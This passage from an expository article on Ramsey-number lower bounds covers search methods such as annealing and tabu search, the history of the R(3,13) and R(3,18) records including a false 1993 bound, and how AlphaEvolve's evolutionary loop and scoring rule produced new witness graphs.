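|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first flip adds the edge between 4 and 8 and lowers the energy from 3 to 2, the lowest any single flip can reach. The graph now has two triangles, 348 and 458. Removing the edge they share brings back the three independent sets, and removing any of their other edges breaks one triangle but creates one independent set of four. No other flip brings the energy below 2 either, so the graph is a local minimum. A search that accepts only improvements stops there, four flips away from a witness. Accepting flips that leave the energy unchanged is enough to escape in this case, but in larger graphs the search usually has to accept worse graphs for a while.

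Simulated annealing proposes flips at random. It accepts a flip if the energy does not rise, and with probability e^(−Δ/T) if the energy would rise by Δ, where T is a number called the temperature. At T = 1 it accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time, and at T = 0.25 less than 2% of the time. The temperature starts high, so that the program can explore widely, and falls gradually until the program rejects almost every flip that would raise the energy.

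At each step, tabu search takes the best available flip, even if that raises the energy. The next step would then tend to undo the flip, so the program keeps a tabu list of recent changes or recent graphs and does not return to them. Piwakowski applied this to whole groups of edges in cyclic and two-ring graphs, and set the length of the list to between a tenth and three tenths of the number of groups. His search allowed only graphs with no independent set of the forbidden size, so it only had to count cliques. *Lower and Upper Bounds for Small Canonical and Ordered Ramsey Numbers* (2025) describes a version that changes single edges and stores a short fingerprint of every graph it has visited. Exoo's *Some New Ramsey Colorings* (1998) combined annealing with tabu search and obtained several new bounds.

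The weight w matters a great deal when one forbidden set is much smaller than the other. Exoo and Tatarevic (2015), in *New Lower Bounds for 28 Classical Ramsey Numbers*, observed that with equal weights a search tends to remove the large forbidden sets and leave many small ones. Their rule of thumb is to start with a weight between k/3 and (k/3)² for each triangle, which is about 4 to 19 for R(3,13) and 6 to 36 for R(3,18). They also changed the weights during the search, giving more weight to whichever kind of violation had recently been more common. In the search for R(3,11), Exoo let the weight of a triangle vary between 1 and 13. Changing the weight changes which graphs are local minima, so a search stuck under one weight may be able to move under another.

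### Why searches stall just above zero

A graph with only one or two violations can be very hard to fix. By that stage, many sets of k vertices contain exactly one edge. Removing such an edge to break a triangle makes every set that contained only that edge independent. Adding an edge to break up an independent set is no easier, because most pairs of non-adjacent vertices have a common neighbour, so joining them would create a new triangle.

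Cremer measures this with what he calls the breaking cost, the smallest net increase in violations from flipping any edge involved in one. During his search for R(6,8), one graph had only six violations but a breaking cost of 100. Its energy suggested that it was nearly finished, but flipping any edge in a violation would have added at least 100 violations overall. Cremer's programs therefore made preparatory flips, which left the existing violations in place but lowered the breaking cost to 7, and further searching led to a witness. In one of his searches for R(8,10), the number of violations had to rise from one to 140 before it reached zero.

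A triangle-free graph on 40 vertices with no independent set of ten would prove that R(3,10) = 41. Exoo found 810 different graphs on 40 vertices that have exactly one triangle and no independent set of ten. Removing any edge of the triangle makes the graph triangle-free, but since R(3,10) = 41 is still unproven, it must also create an independent set of ten in every case. The 810 graphs are only weak evidence that a witness exists, because they could all exist even if no witness does.

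### Exoo and Tatarevic's algebraic starts

Local search works better from a good starting graph than from a random one, and algebraic constructions can provide a good one. Exoo and Tatarevic first look for a cyclic graph of the desired size. If that fails and the number of vertices is not prime, they try block-circulant graphs. If neither search succeeds but one comes close, they take its best graph, drop the symmetry requirement, and continue by flipping single edges. Each stage searches a larger space of graphs than the one before. The table applies their formula to the two sizes relevant to R(3,13) and R(3,18).

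| Structure | Choices for 60 vertices | Choices for 99 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 30 | 49 |
| Three rings of equal size | 90 | 147 |
| No symmetry | 1,770 | 4,851 |

The last stage is needed because violations in a symmetric graph come in groups. Rotating a forbidden set in a cyclic graph gives another forbidden set, so on a prime number n of vertices the number of violations is a multiple of n. For R(5,10), the starting graph was cyclic on 149 vertices and had 149 forbidden cliques of five and no independent set of ten. A change that preserves the symmetry can only remove all 149 cliques or none. Exoo and Tatarevic applied a local search, deleted one troublesome vertex and searched again, which produced a witness on 148 vertices.

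Four of Exoo and Tatarevic's other bounds, for R(4,13) to R(4,16), start from a well-known cyclic graph on 127 vertices that is a witness for R(4,12). Its differences are the cubes modulo 127, just as the differences in the 13-vertex graph above (1, 5, 8 and 12) are the cubes modulo 13. Exoo and Tatarevic put copies of the 127-vertex graph together, trimmed the result to the size they needed, and repaired it edge by edge. This raised the bound for R(4,13) from 133 to 138 and the one for R(4,14) from 141 to 147.

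None of their 18 new bounds for two colours concerns R(3,k), so the paper is evidence for the general method and not for its use on triangle-free graphs. The authors also judged the method partly by trial and error. For R(4,8) they started from block-circulant graphs on 60 vertices. Two of these led to a witness on 58 vertices after a local search and the removal of two vertices. One of the two had started with 60 cliques of four and 45 independent sets of eight. Many other starting graphs had fewer than 100 violations, some fewer than 50, but the same treatment failed on them. They then used more than a month of processor time to look for a witness on 59 vertices, but the best graph still had three cliques of four.

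## The earlier records for R(3,13) and R(3,18)

In the 60 years before AlphaEvolve's result, the correct lower bound for R(3,13) rose only from 58 to 60. The bound for R(3,18) rose from 98 to 99 between 2001 and 2006 and stayed there for 20 years. The table includes one bound that turned out to be false.

| Number | Lower bound | Year | Holder | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 58 | 1966 | Kalbfleisch | 57 vertices |
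| R(3,13) | 60 (false) | 1993 | Xie and Zhang | 59 vertices, cyclic |
| R(3,13) | 59 | 1996 | Piwakowski | 58 vertices, two rings of 29 |
| R(3,13) | 60 | 2015 | Kolodyazhny | 59 vertices, not cyclic |
| R(3,13) | 61 | 2026 | Nagda and colleagues | 60 vertices, not cyclic |
| R(3,18) | 98 | 2000 or earlier | Wang, Wang and Yan | 97 vertices, cyclic |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 2006 | Exoo | 98 vertices, not cyclic |
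| R(3,18) | 100 | 2026 | Nagda and colleagues | 99 vertices, not cyclic |

### The false bound of 60

J. G. Kalbfleisch proved R(3,13) ≥ 58 in a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo in January 1966. In 1993, Xie Jiguo and Zhang Xiaoxian announced a lower bound of 60 in a three-page paper, written in Chinese, in the *Journal of Lanzhou Railway Institute*. Radziszowski's survey listed their bound in 1995.

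Their graph was cyclic, with 59 vertices, and two vertices shared an edge when they were 1, 3, 5, 7, 16 or 25 steps apart around the ring. It has no triangles, and every vertex has 12 neighbours, the most that a (3,13)-graph allows. But it also has independent sets of 13 vertices, and Piwakowski printed one of them:

0, 2, 6, 10, 14, 20, 24, 28, 32, 38, 42, 46, 50

A reader can check this by hand. All 13 numbers are even and the largest is 50, so any two of them differ by an even number between 2 and 50. The only such differences that give an edge are 16 and 34 (34 steps one way round the ring is 25 steps the other way). No two of the 13 numbers differ by 16 or 34, so there is no edge among them.

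Because the graph is symmetric, rotating the set around the ring gives 59 different independent sets, and their mirror images are another 59, so there are at least 118. Piwakowski does not explain how Xie and Zhang missed them. Changing the list of differences could not have restored the bound, because no cyclic (3,13)-graph has more than 57 vertices.

### Piwakowski's 59

In the same note, Piwakowski proved a lower bound of 59, one more than Kalbfleisch's. It comes from the graph with two rings of 29 vertices, whose possible edges fall into 57 groups.

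The search began with all 57 groups present. That graph has no independent set of even two vertices, but it has 30,856 triangles. The tabu search then added or removed one group at a time until no triangles were left, by which point only 12 groups remained:

- In the first ring, vertices 3, 4, 10 or 12 steps apart share an edge.
- In the second ring, vertices 2, 3, 10 or 14 steps apart share an edge.
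- Vertex i of the first ring shares an edge with vertices i, i + 5, i + 13 and i + 18 of the second, counting modulo 29.

Every vertex therefore has eight neighbours in its own ring and four in the other, for a total of 12, which is again the maximum. The graph has 348 edges.

It is easy to see that the graph has no triangles. The differences within each ring form a sum-free set, so no triangle lies inside one ring. A triangle across both rings would need two adjacent vertices in one ring with a common neighbour in the other. But vertices with a common neighbour in the other ring are 5, 8, 11 or 13 steps apart, and no edge in either ring joins vertices at those distances. Ruling out independent sets of 13 vertices takes a computer search.

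Piwakowski's note gives new lower bounds for seven Ramsey numbers. Cyclic graphs were enough for six of them, and only R(3,13) needed two rings. Radziszowski and Kreher had earlier searched cyclic graphs exhaustively, and Piwakowski's program quickly found examples that matched almost all of their bounds, which is some evidence that his method searched well.

### Kolodyazhny's 60

In 2015, twenty-two years after the false proof, M. Kolodyazhny published a correct proof of R(3,13) ≥ 60. It appeared in a Russian article from Tyumen whose title translates as "New lower bounds for the Ramsey numbers R(3,12) and R(3,13)". The article also raised the lower bound for R(3,12) from 52 to 53. In 2016 Kolodyazhny added R(3,14) ≥ 67 and R(3,15) ≥ 74.

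Later papers contain little about how Kolodyazhny searched. Radziszowski's survey lists the bounds without describing a method. Nagda and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve's programs with earlier methods for several Ramsey numbers, but not R(3,13). For R(3,14) and R(3,15), the survey cites only a personal communication and graphs on a web forum.

The size of the 59-vertex graph rules out the most common constructions. It is too large to be cyclic, and because 59 is prime, its vertices cannot form several rings of equal size. Any symmetry it has must be less regular, such as two rings of 29 vertices with one extra vertex, and Kolodyazhny may have used no symmetry at all.

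Radziszowski writes that Kolodyazhny improved the four bounds "somewhat surprisingly". The survey gives no reason, but the age of the old records is probably part of it. Exoo had set the records for R(3,12) in 1998 and R(3,14) in 1992, and Piwakowski's record for R(3,13) dated from 1996. Wang Qingxian and Wang Gongben had published the one for R(3,15) in 1989. The four records had lasted 17 to 27 years, and Kolodyazhny beat each of them by one.

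### From 98 to 99 for R(3,18)

The bound of 98 came from a cyclic graph on 97 vertices by Wang Qingxian, Wang Gongben and Yan Shuda. Radziszowski's July 2000 and July 2001 revisions both list this bound and cite a preprint titled "A Search Algorithm And New Lower Bounds for Ramsey Numbers r(3,q)". The work is probably some years older, since Piwakowski cited a paper of that title as forthcoming in 1996.

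Since 97 vertices is the limit for a cyclic (3,18)-graph, any further improvement had to come from a graph of another kind.

Nagda and colleagues credit the bound of 99 to Geoffrey Exoo of Indiana State University, citing a personal communication and Exoo's online collection of Ramsey graphs, which they date to 2006. There is no published account of how Exoo found the 98-vertex graph. Nagda and colleagues mention that many older records likewise rest on personal communications with no published algorithm, and they leave R(3,18) out of their comparison of methods.

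Exoo's 98-vertex graph may be a Cayley colouring that is not cyclic. Radziszowski notes that several of the constructions Exoo communicated in 2005 and 2006 are of this type, but the survey does not identify this graph as one of them. In a Cayley colouring, the vertices are the elements of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Whether two vertices share an edge depends only on the operation that leads from one to the other. In a cyclic graph, the operations are the rotations of a ring. Exoo's graph may instead use a group like the 49 rotations and 49 reflections of a regular 49-sided polygon, which also has 98 elements.

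### The survey as a register of records

Most of these dates and credits are known because Radziszowski has kept the survey up to date for more than 30 years. It began as a technical report in 1993, and the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* posted the first public version in August 1994, with 28 pages and 208 references. The April 2026 revision has 149 pages and 1,066 references. It lists the best known bounds for each Ramsey number and who proved them, including results that nobody has written up as a paper.

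Researchers use these entries as the baseline for new work. Nagda and colleagues used the survey to set the graph sizes that AlphaEvolve had to beat. Cremer compares the new bounds for R(6,8) and R(8,10) with the April 2026 revision. Tatarevic (2026), in *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)*, does the same for a problem with four colours instead of two, for which the survey listed an upper bound of 62.

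The survey also lists known errors, including the false value of 60 for R(3,13), which Radziszowski still mentions in 2026. These notes are useful because people can keep citing a wrong value after it has been refuted. For example, some authors still cite a claim from the web that R(5,5) = 50, although others have refuted it more than once and the upper bound is now 46.

The survey's main weakness as a list of known bounds is that it can lack a new record for years. Radziszowski updated it every year until 2002, but since then the gaps between updates have been two to four years.

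### The neighbouring records

The table compares the lower bounds around R(3,13) and R(3,18) in the survey's July 2001 and April 2026 revisions. The years are those of the publications or communications the survey cites.

| Number | Bound in April 2026 | Holder | Bound in July 2001 | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,12) | 53 | Kolodyazhny, 2015 | 52 | Exoo, 1998 |
| R(3,13) | 61 | Nagda and colleagues, 2026 | 59 | Piwakowski, 1996 |
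| R(3,14) | 67 | Kolodyazhny, 2016 | 66 | Exoo, 1992 |
| R(3,15) | 74 | Kolodyazhny, 2016 | 73 | Wang and Wang, 1989 |
| R(3,16) | 82 | Exoo, 2013 | 79 | Wang and Wang, 1989 |
| R(3,17) | 92 | Wang, Wang and Yan, preprint | 92 | Wang, Wang and Yan, preprint |
| R(3,18) | 100 | Nagda and colleagues, 2026 | 98 | Wang, Wang and Yan, preprint |
| R(3,19) | 106 | Wang, Wang and Yan, preprint | 106 | Wang, Wang and Yan, preprint |

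The 2001 records for R(3,15) through R(3,19) were all the best lower bounds that cyclic graphs can give. Less symmetrical graphs have since beaten three of them, but nobody has improved the bounds for R(3,17) and R(3,19) in at least 25 years. Either cyclic graphs are exceptionally good for these two numbers, or the searches have missed better graphs.

The biggest gain was for R(3,16), where Exoo raised the lower bound by three. The survey cites a 2013 manuscript, "Ramsey Colorings from p-Groups", which it still lists as in preparation. A p-group is a group whose number of elements is a power of a prime. The record requires a graph on 81 vertices, and 81 is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, so Exoo very likely built the graph from a group with 81 elements.

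Nagda and colleagues report that, among these eight numbers, AlphaEvolve beat the records for R(3,13) and R(3,18) and matched those for R(3,16), R(3,17) and R(3,19). They list no result for R(3,12), R(3,14) or R(3,15), the three numbers for which Kolodyazhny still holds the record, and they do not say whether AlphaEvolve tried these and fell short. It has beaten only one of Kolodyazhny's four bounds, and there is no evidence that it can match the other three.

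A lower bound for R(3,k − 1) implies only a weak lower bound for R(3,k). R(3,k) is always at least 3 more than R(3,k − 1), so the new bounds imply R(3,14) ≥ 64 and R(3,19) ≥ 103, both three below the existing records. In the same way, the bounds for R(3,12) and R(3,17) imply only R(3,13) ≥ 56 and R(3,18) ≥ 95. Improving on these implied bounds requires finding a new graph for each number.

It is hard to say which of AlphaEvolve's two improvements was more difficult. R(3,13) is in the survey's main table of small Ramsey numbers, whose lower bounds Radziszowski regards as hard to improve. R(3,18) is in a table of larger numbers, where he expects some of the bounds to be easier to beat. By that measure, raising the bound for R(3,13) to 61 was harder. Exoo's 99 for R(3,18) lasted longer than Kolodyazhny's 60 for R(3,13), 20 years against 11, but the age of a record is a poor measure of difficulty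 because it also depends on how many people have tried to break it.

### Since April 2026

As of November 2026, no preprint appears to have raised the lower bound for R(3,13) above 61 or for R(3,18) above 100. Someone could still have posted a better graph on a personal website or a forum, as Exoo and Kolodyazhny did.

Other Ramsey bounds have since improved, again with help from AI. Cremer's results of October 2026 raised the bound for R(6,8) by one and the bound for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. An AI coding agent wrote and ran the search code under Cremer's guidance, starting from graphs that other people had published. Another AlphaEvolve bound, R(4,20) ≥ 237, given by Nagda and colleagues, is also out of date, well below the 252 already mentioned.

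## How AlphaEvolve searched for search programs

Nagda and colleagues wrote a procedure in which AlphaEvolve produces search programs, and they used it for every Ramsey number they tried. Piwakowski and Exoo, by contrast, wrote their search programs themselves.

*AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind's announcement of 14 May 2025, describes a cycle in which a language model rewrites a program, an automatic scorer runs and grades the new version, and a database stores it with its grade. The model then receives the better programs as material for the next rewrite. At launch, Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro shared the rewriting. Flash was faster and produced more ideas, while Pro was stronger and produced better ones.

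AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It ran the same kind of cycle on a smaller scale and found, among other things, new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible in a certain finite space with no three on a line. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model. Its scorer can also run for hours on many processors, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes on one.

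The search improves the stock of programs but does not change the language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that systems of this kind use an already trained model and do not train it further on the problem.

### Evolving programs that search

Such a cycle can be used to find a graph in two ways. In the simpler one, each program constructs one graph directly, for example by joining all vertices whose difference lies in a certain set. Romera Paredes (2024), who led the work on FunSearch, argues that this scales well because a short program can describe a large object. A 60-vertex graph involves 1,770 yes-or-no choices, but a program can construct a cyclic graph of that size in a few lines.

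However, an ordinary local search that flips edges can examine a huge number of graphs in the time a language model takes to write one program. Georgiev and colleagues therefore use what they call search mode, in which every program is itself a search. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One request to the language model then starts a search through perhaps millions of candidates.

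Nagda and colleagues also evolve programs that search, so one search runs inside another. The inner search is an ordinary program that changes a graph's edges and may use any of the techniques described earlier, such as simulated annealing or one-vertex extension. The outer search changes only that program's code and evaluates the program solely by the graphs it produces.

Search mode suits irregular graphs that no simple formula produces, because the inner search can find them. But Georgiev and colleagues point out that the evolved programs can be hard to interpret.

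### Algorithm 1

The outer search takes up 15 lines of pseudocode in the Ramsey paper, under the name Algorithm 1. Its inputs are r, s and the number of vertices in the largest witness known so far. For R(3,13) these are 3, 13 and 59, and for R(3,18) they are 3, 18 and 98. It runs as follows:

1. Start a population that contains one program, which returns an empty graph.
2. Select a parent program from the population.
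3. Have the language model write a changed version of it.
4. Run the new program, which returns two graphs, G1 and G2.
5. Check whether G1 contains a clique of r vertices or an independent set of s vertices. If it does, the program scores −1.
6. If it does not, score the program by the number of vertices in G1. If G2 has more vertices than G1, add a bonus that depends on how few forbidden sets G2 contains.
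7. Put the new program into the population with its score, and go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.
8. Return the program with the highest score.

The starting program only returns an empty graph. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users should provide code that already works correctly but needs improvement, and this program barely meets that description. In their earlier work on approximation, Nagda and colleagues gave an example of a starting program that already contained a search, which made random changes to a structure for 1,000 seconds and kept those that raised the score. For the Ramsey numbers, the language model had to write even a basic search like this itself.

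Although the starting graph was empty, the search had prior knowledge to draw on. The model could reproduce the graphs for R(3,3) and R(3,4) from memory, and its training had evidently covered standard methods such as simulated annealing. The program it produced for R(4,16) tries only graphs with 155 to 180 vertices, a range that includes the old record of 169. Either the model had learned roughly where the record stood during training, or the prompt contained a hint.

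For step 2, Nagda and colleagues say only that selection depends on performance. Their earlier paper describes a genetic algorithm that picks several previous programs with high scores while keeping them varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two standard ways to maintain this variety. An island model keeps several populations that evolve mostly separately, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Without a method like these, every program would soon descend from the first one that did well, and a different idea that needed a few more steps to score well would be lost.

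The model usually creates a new program by editing an existing one, called the parent. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the format, in which the model responds with one or more replacements, each giving a passage from the parent and the code to put in its place. Ordinary software then applies them and passes the resulting child program to the scorer.

Step 5 checks the graph itself and ignores anything the program reports about it, so a program with a faulty independent-set test gains nothing by returning a bad graph. The test is also strict. If a program's G1 has 60 vertices, no independent set of 13 vertices and just one triangle, the program scores −1, less than one that returns a single vertex. But deleting one corner of the triangle leaves a valid 59-vertex graph. A program that returns this graph as G1 and the flawed 60-vertex graph as G2 scores almost 118.5. G2 thus lets a program get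 credit for a nearly valid graph, while G1 must still be valid.

In step 7, the pseudocode adds every new program to the population, including those that scored −1. Other descriptions of AlphaEvolve differ. In the paper on encryption, only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database, and in *ThetaEvolve*, the database has a limited size and drops some programs when it is full. The pseudocode may omit these details.

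### What a larger graph earns

A valid G1 earns one point per vertex if it is smaller than the record, two per vertex if it equals the record, and four per vertex if it is larger. The table gives the scores for graph sizes near the two old records, before any bonus.

| Number | One vertex below the record | Equal to the record | One vertex above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 58 vertices: 58 | 59 vertices: 118 | 60 vertices: 240 |
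| R(3,18) | 97 vertices: 97 | 98 vertices: 196 | 99 vertices: 396 |

For R(3,13), going from 58 to 59 vertices adds 60 points, and going from 59 to 60 adds 122. Going from 60 to 61 would add only four.

These jumps do not change the ranking of the programs, since a larger valid graph would score higher even at one point per vertex. They affect selection only if the rule uses the size of the scores and not just the ranking. For instance, if the chance of becoming a parent were proportional to the score, a program that reached 60 vertices would be about four times as likely to be chosen as one that reached 58. At one point per vertex, the two would have nearly equal chances. The jumps could also influence the language model, because in the earlier paper the prompt contains the scores along with the programs.

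### What the second graph earns

The score includes a bonus for G2 because the number of vertices is a coarse measure. Hundreds of programs may get stuck at 58 vertices, and some of them may be much closer to 59 than others. The earlier paper calls for a smooth scoring function, one that changes gradually as a structure gets closer to meeting the requirements, so that small improvements can guide the search. It describes designing this function as the part that takes the most creativity and expertise.

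Write v₂ for the number of vertices in G2. The bonus compares the forbidden sets in G2 with the number E that one would expect in a random graph of the same size, in which each pair of vertices has an even chance of being joined:

bonus = ½ × max(0, 1 − (forbidden sets in G2) / E)

E = C(v₂, r) / 2^(r(r−1)/2) + C(v₂, s) / 2^(s(s−1)/2)

C(v₂, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the v₂ vertices. Any r vertices form r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that every pair is joined is (1/2)^(r(r − 1)/2). The second term is the corresponding expression for independent sets of s vertices.

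R(3,3) is small enough to work through the scoring rule by hand. Suppose G1 is the five-cycle, which matches the record of five vertices and so adds 10 points. G2 adds a sixth vertex with the same neighbours as vertex 0, namely 1 and 4. This graph has no triangle, but vertex 0 and its copy form an independent set of three with vertex 2 and another with vertex 3, so it contains two forbidden sets. A random graph on six vertices has an average of 20 / 8 = 2.5 triangles and 2.5 independent sets of three, so E is 5. The bonus is ½ × (1 − 2/5) = 0.3, and the program scores 10.3.

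The bonus for a promising G2 is at most half a point, while each extra vertex in G1 adds at least one point. The bonus therefore affects the ranking only between programs whose valid G1s are the same size.

For R(3,13), a program might find a witness on 60 vertices and return a G2 on 61. There are 35,990 ways to choose three of the 61 vertices, and an eighth of these, about 4,499, are expected to be triangles. The expected number of independent sets of 13 is only about 0.00000000002, because half of all pairs are joined. E is therefore about 4,499 and consists almost entirely of triangles. But the count for G2 weights both kinds of forbidden set equally, so each triangle or independent set of 13 reduces the bonus by about 0.0001. The next table applies this calculation to several graphs.

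| G2 on 61 vertices | Triangles | Independent sets of 13 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0 | 6.6 trillion | 0 |
| Random, 20% chance of each edge | about 288 | about 181,000 | 0 |
| Random, 27% chance of each edge | about 708 | about 143 | about 0.4 |
| Random, 50% chance of each edge | about 4,499 | almost none | close to 0 |
| 60-vertex witness plus a vertex joined to all the others | at most 360 | 0 | at least 0.46 |
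| Any graph with one forbidden set | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 0.4999 |

A witness on 61 vertices would have at most 366 edges, which is 20% of all pairs. A random graph with that density gets no bonus because it has far too many independent sets. At 27% density, a random graph gets most of the bonus, even though it has about 130 more edges than a witness could have.

An even easier trick, for a program that already has a 60-vertex witness, is to add a vertex and join it to all the others. The new vertex then belongs to no independent set of two or more vertices, and it forms one triangle with each old edge. A 60-vertex witness has at most 360 edges, so the new graph has at most 360 forbidden sets and scores at least 0.46. But the graph is nowhere near a solution, because the new vertex has 60 neighbours, five times the maximum in a witness.

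The bonus rewards a low total of forbidden sets, which is not quite the same as being close to a witness. Once programs have found an easy way to get 0.46, all further progress has to show in the remaining 0.04. Selection by rank would still pick up such small differences, but they would barely affect selection by the size of the scores, since even the full half point is less than 1% of 58. The factors of two and four, however, have an effect only if selection uses the size of the scores. Nagda and colleagues do not describe selection in enough detail to tell how much the bonus or the factors contributed.

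Equal weights are less of a problem here than in the local searches of Exoo and Tatarevic, because an evolved program can use different weights while it changes edges. The scorer applies equal weights only afterwards, when it compares programs.

### What people supplied

Nagda and colleagues wrote the loop, the scoring rule and the starting program, chose the Ramsey numbers, and took the records to beat from Radziszowski's survey. AlphaEvolve produced the search programs. The authors say the human effort went into Algorithm 1. In their earlier work, by contrast, they had to reorganize whole proofs by hand before AlphaEvolve could help. For the travelling salesman problem, for example, they had to separate out a small component that a program could score on its own.

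Ramsey numbers need no such preparation, because a program can check and score the graph directly. In the earlier work, checking some structures was so slow that the authors also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, in one case by a factor of 10,000. For the Ramsey graphs, they report that counting cliques and independent sets was not a bottleneck.

AlphaEvolve can still fail when candidates are quick to check, as they are for Hadamard matrices. These are square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The earlier paper also reports a failed attempt to construct one with 668 rows, though nobody knows whether a Hadamard matrix of that size exists. AlphaEvolve also failed to reproduce a known matrix with 428 rows, although a construction had been public since 2005. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the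 score does not improve gradually as candidates approach a solution.

The setup was the same for every Ramsey number except for r, s and the record, but each evolved program seems to work only for the number it evolved for. The authors report that success did not carry over to other numbers even when they let the programs run for a reasonably long time. Algorithm 1 scores a program on one Ramsey number at a time, so it does not favour programs that also work for others. Georgiev and colleagues have also used AlphaEvolve in a mode that scores a program on many sizes at once, to look for a general construction.

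### What the paper does not report

The Ramsey paper does not name the language model that rewrote the programs. It mentions Gemini 3 only as the model that summarized the finished code. The choice of model could matter a good deal. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of input and a thirtieth as much per unit of output. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many requests but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it did not find the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, possibly because the weaker models added variety.

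The Ramsey paper also does not report the number of generations, the time allowed for each program or the total cost. Algorithm 1 runs "while compute budget remaining", but the paper does not give the budget. Figures from other problems are a poor guide. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound in their simple test problem with a few dollars' worth of language-model use, but they chose that problem partly because it was quick to score. The Ramsey paper does not give the number of separate attempts behind each result either, so readers cannot tell whether finding the 60-vertex graph took one run or many.

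It is also unclear whether each program starts from scratch or from a graph that earlier programs found. In the search mode of Georgiev and colleagues, a new program can continue from the best object found so far, and several programs in sequence often produce the final result. Algorithm 1 runs each program without input, which suggests a fresh start every time, but pseudocode often omits such details. If programs did inherit graphs, running only the final one might not reproduce the record graph.

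None of this affects the two bounds, which depend only on the graphs, but it does limit what one can conclude about the method. The most serious omission is a comparison with a search that doesn't use evolution. A fair test would give the same computing time to a well-written conventional program, such as one that extends cyclic graphs one vertex at a time and repairs them by simulated annealing. A second test would have the language model write the same number of programs independently, without parents or selection. If either had found a 60-vertex witness about as quickly, the evolutionary loop would deserve little of the credit for the result.

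The paper compares how its programs and earlier methods work, but not how much computing they need. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements on their own list of problems. They think its main advantage is that each new problem takes little preparation, usually no more than a few hours.

Work by others does not supply the missing comparison for R(3,13) or R(3,18) either. *RAMSEY IS BACK* (2026) looks for cyclic graphs with integer programming, a standard optimization method that involves no evolution, but no cyclic graph is large enough to match either new bound. The paper also notes that AlphaEvolve matched many records but improved only nine, and treats this as a sign of how hard such bounds are to raise.

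## The two programs that found the graphs

The program that found the 60-vertex graph for R(3,13) (Algorithm 2 in the paper) starts from a cyclic graph, adds vertices one at a time, and uses simulated annealing to fix the resulting violations of the Ramsey conditions. The program for R(3,18) (Algorithm 3) builds graphs from sum-free sets and extends them greedily. Its published description doesn't mention annealing. Google's Gemini 3 model wrote both descriptions from the finished code, and Nagda and colleagues checked them against the code.

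The descriptions are outlines, and some of those for other Ramsey numbers contain mistakes. The R(3,20) program is described as starting from the Paley graph on 43 vertices, which does not exist. A Paley graph has the numbers modulo a prime as its vertices, with an edge between two numbers whenever their difference is a square. This works only if the prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 43 leaves remainder 3. The R(3,10) program starts from the Paley graph on 29 vertices, which Gemini 3 described as close to meeting the requirements even though it has 406 triangles. Anyone who wants to rebuild Algorithm 2 or 3 would therefore do better to work from the code.

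### R(3,13): growing a cyclic graph

Algorithm 2 works in five steps:

1. Build a random cyclic graph with no triangle and no independent set of 13 vertices, and make it as large as possible.
2. Add one vertex.
3. Propose several sets of neighbours for the new vertex, chosen to meet the old graph's independent sets of 12 vertices.
4. Start a short annealing run from each proposal and compare the results.
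5. Give the best one a full annealing run, with weights that shift towards whichever kind of violation dominates. If this removes every violation, go back to step 2 with the larger graph.

Step 1 can supply at most 57 of the 60 vertices, because Coniglio, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *An Integer Programming Approach to Compute Lower Bounds for Ramsey Numbers*, ruled out cyclic (3,13)-graphs of every size from 58 to 67. Their program took 24 seconds of processor time for all ten sizes, and its result agrees with Kuznetsov's earlier search. AlphaEvolve's program therefore had to add at least three vertices, and more if its random start was smaller.

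Step 3 matters because neighbours chosen at random would miss many of these sets. Twelve vertices picked at random from 59 miss a given set of 12 about 5% of the time. In a graph with 10,000 such sets, around 470 would become independent sets of 13 when the new vertex was added. Picking neighbours that belong to many of the sets lowers this number, but it may create triangles.

Step 4 presumably uses short runs because a graph's initial number of violations is a poor guide to how hard the graph is to repair. A brief trial gives a better idea, so the program can then spend most of its time on the most promising graph.

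In step 5, the changing weights affect which flips the search accepts. Suppose that removing an edge breaks one triangle but creates two independent sets of 13. With both weights at 1, this flip raises the energy by 1. With the triangle weight at 3, the same flip lowers the energy by 1, so a search whose graph has too many triangles will accept it immediately. Once independent sets become the bigger problem, the weights shift the other way.

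### R(3,18): three ways to build a graph

Algorithm 3 works through increasing graph sizes, starting at 60 vertices. At each size it has three strategies for building a (3,18)-graph. When it succeeds, it saves the graph and moves on to the next size.

The cyclic strategy picks a maximal sum-free set of distances, meaning that no other distance can be added without creating a triangle. Because a sum-free set produces no triangles, the program only has to check for independent sets. On 97 vertices, the set can contain at most eight of the 48 possible distances around the ring, since each distance gives every vertex two neighbours and no vertex can have more than 17. There are 377 million ways to choose eight distances out of 48, but only about 8 million if graphs that differ only in how their vertices are numbered count as one. A program can test that many, so reaching 97 vertices is relatively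 easy.

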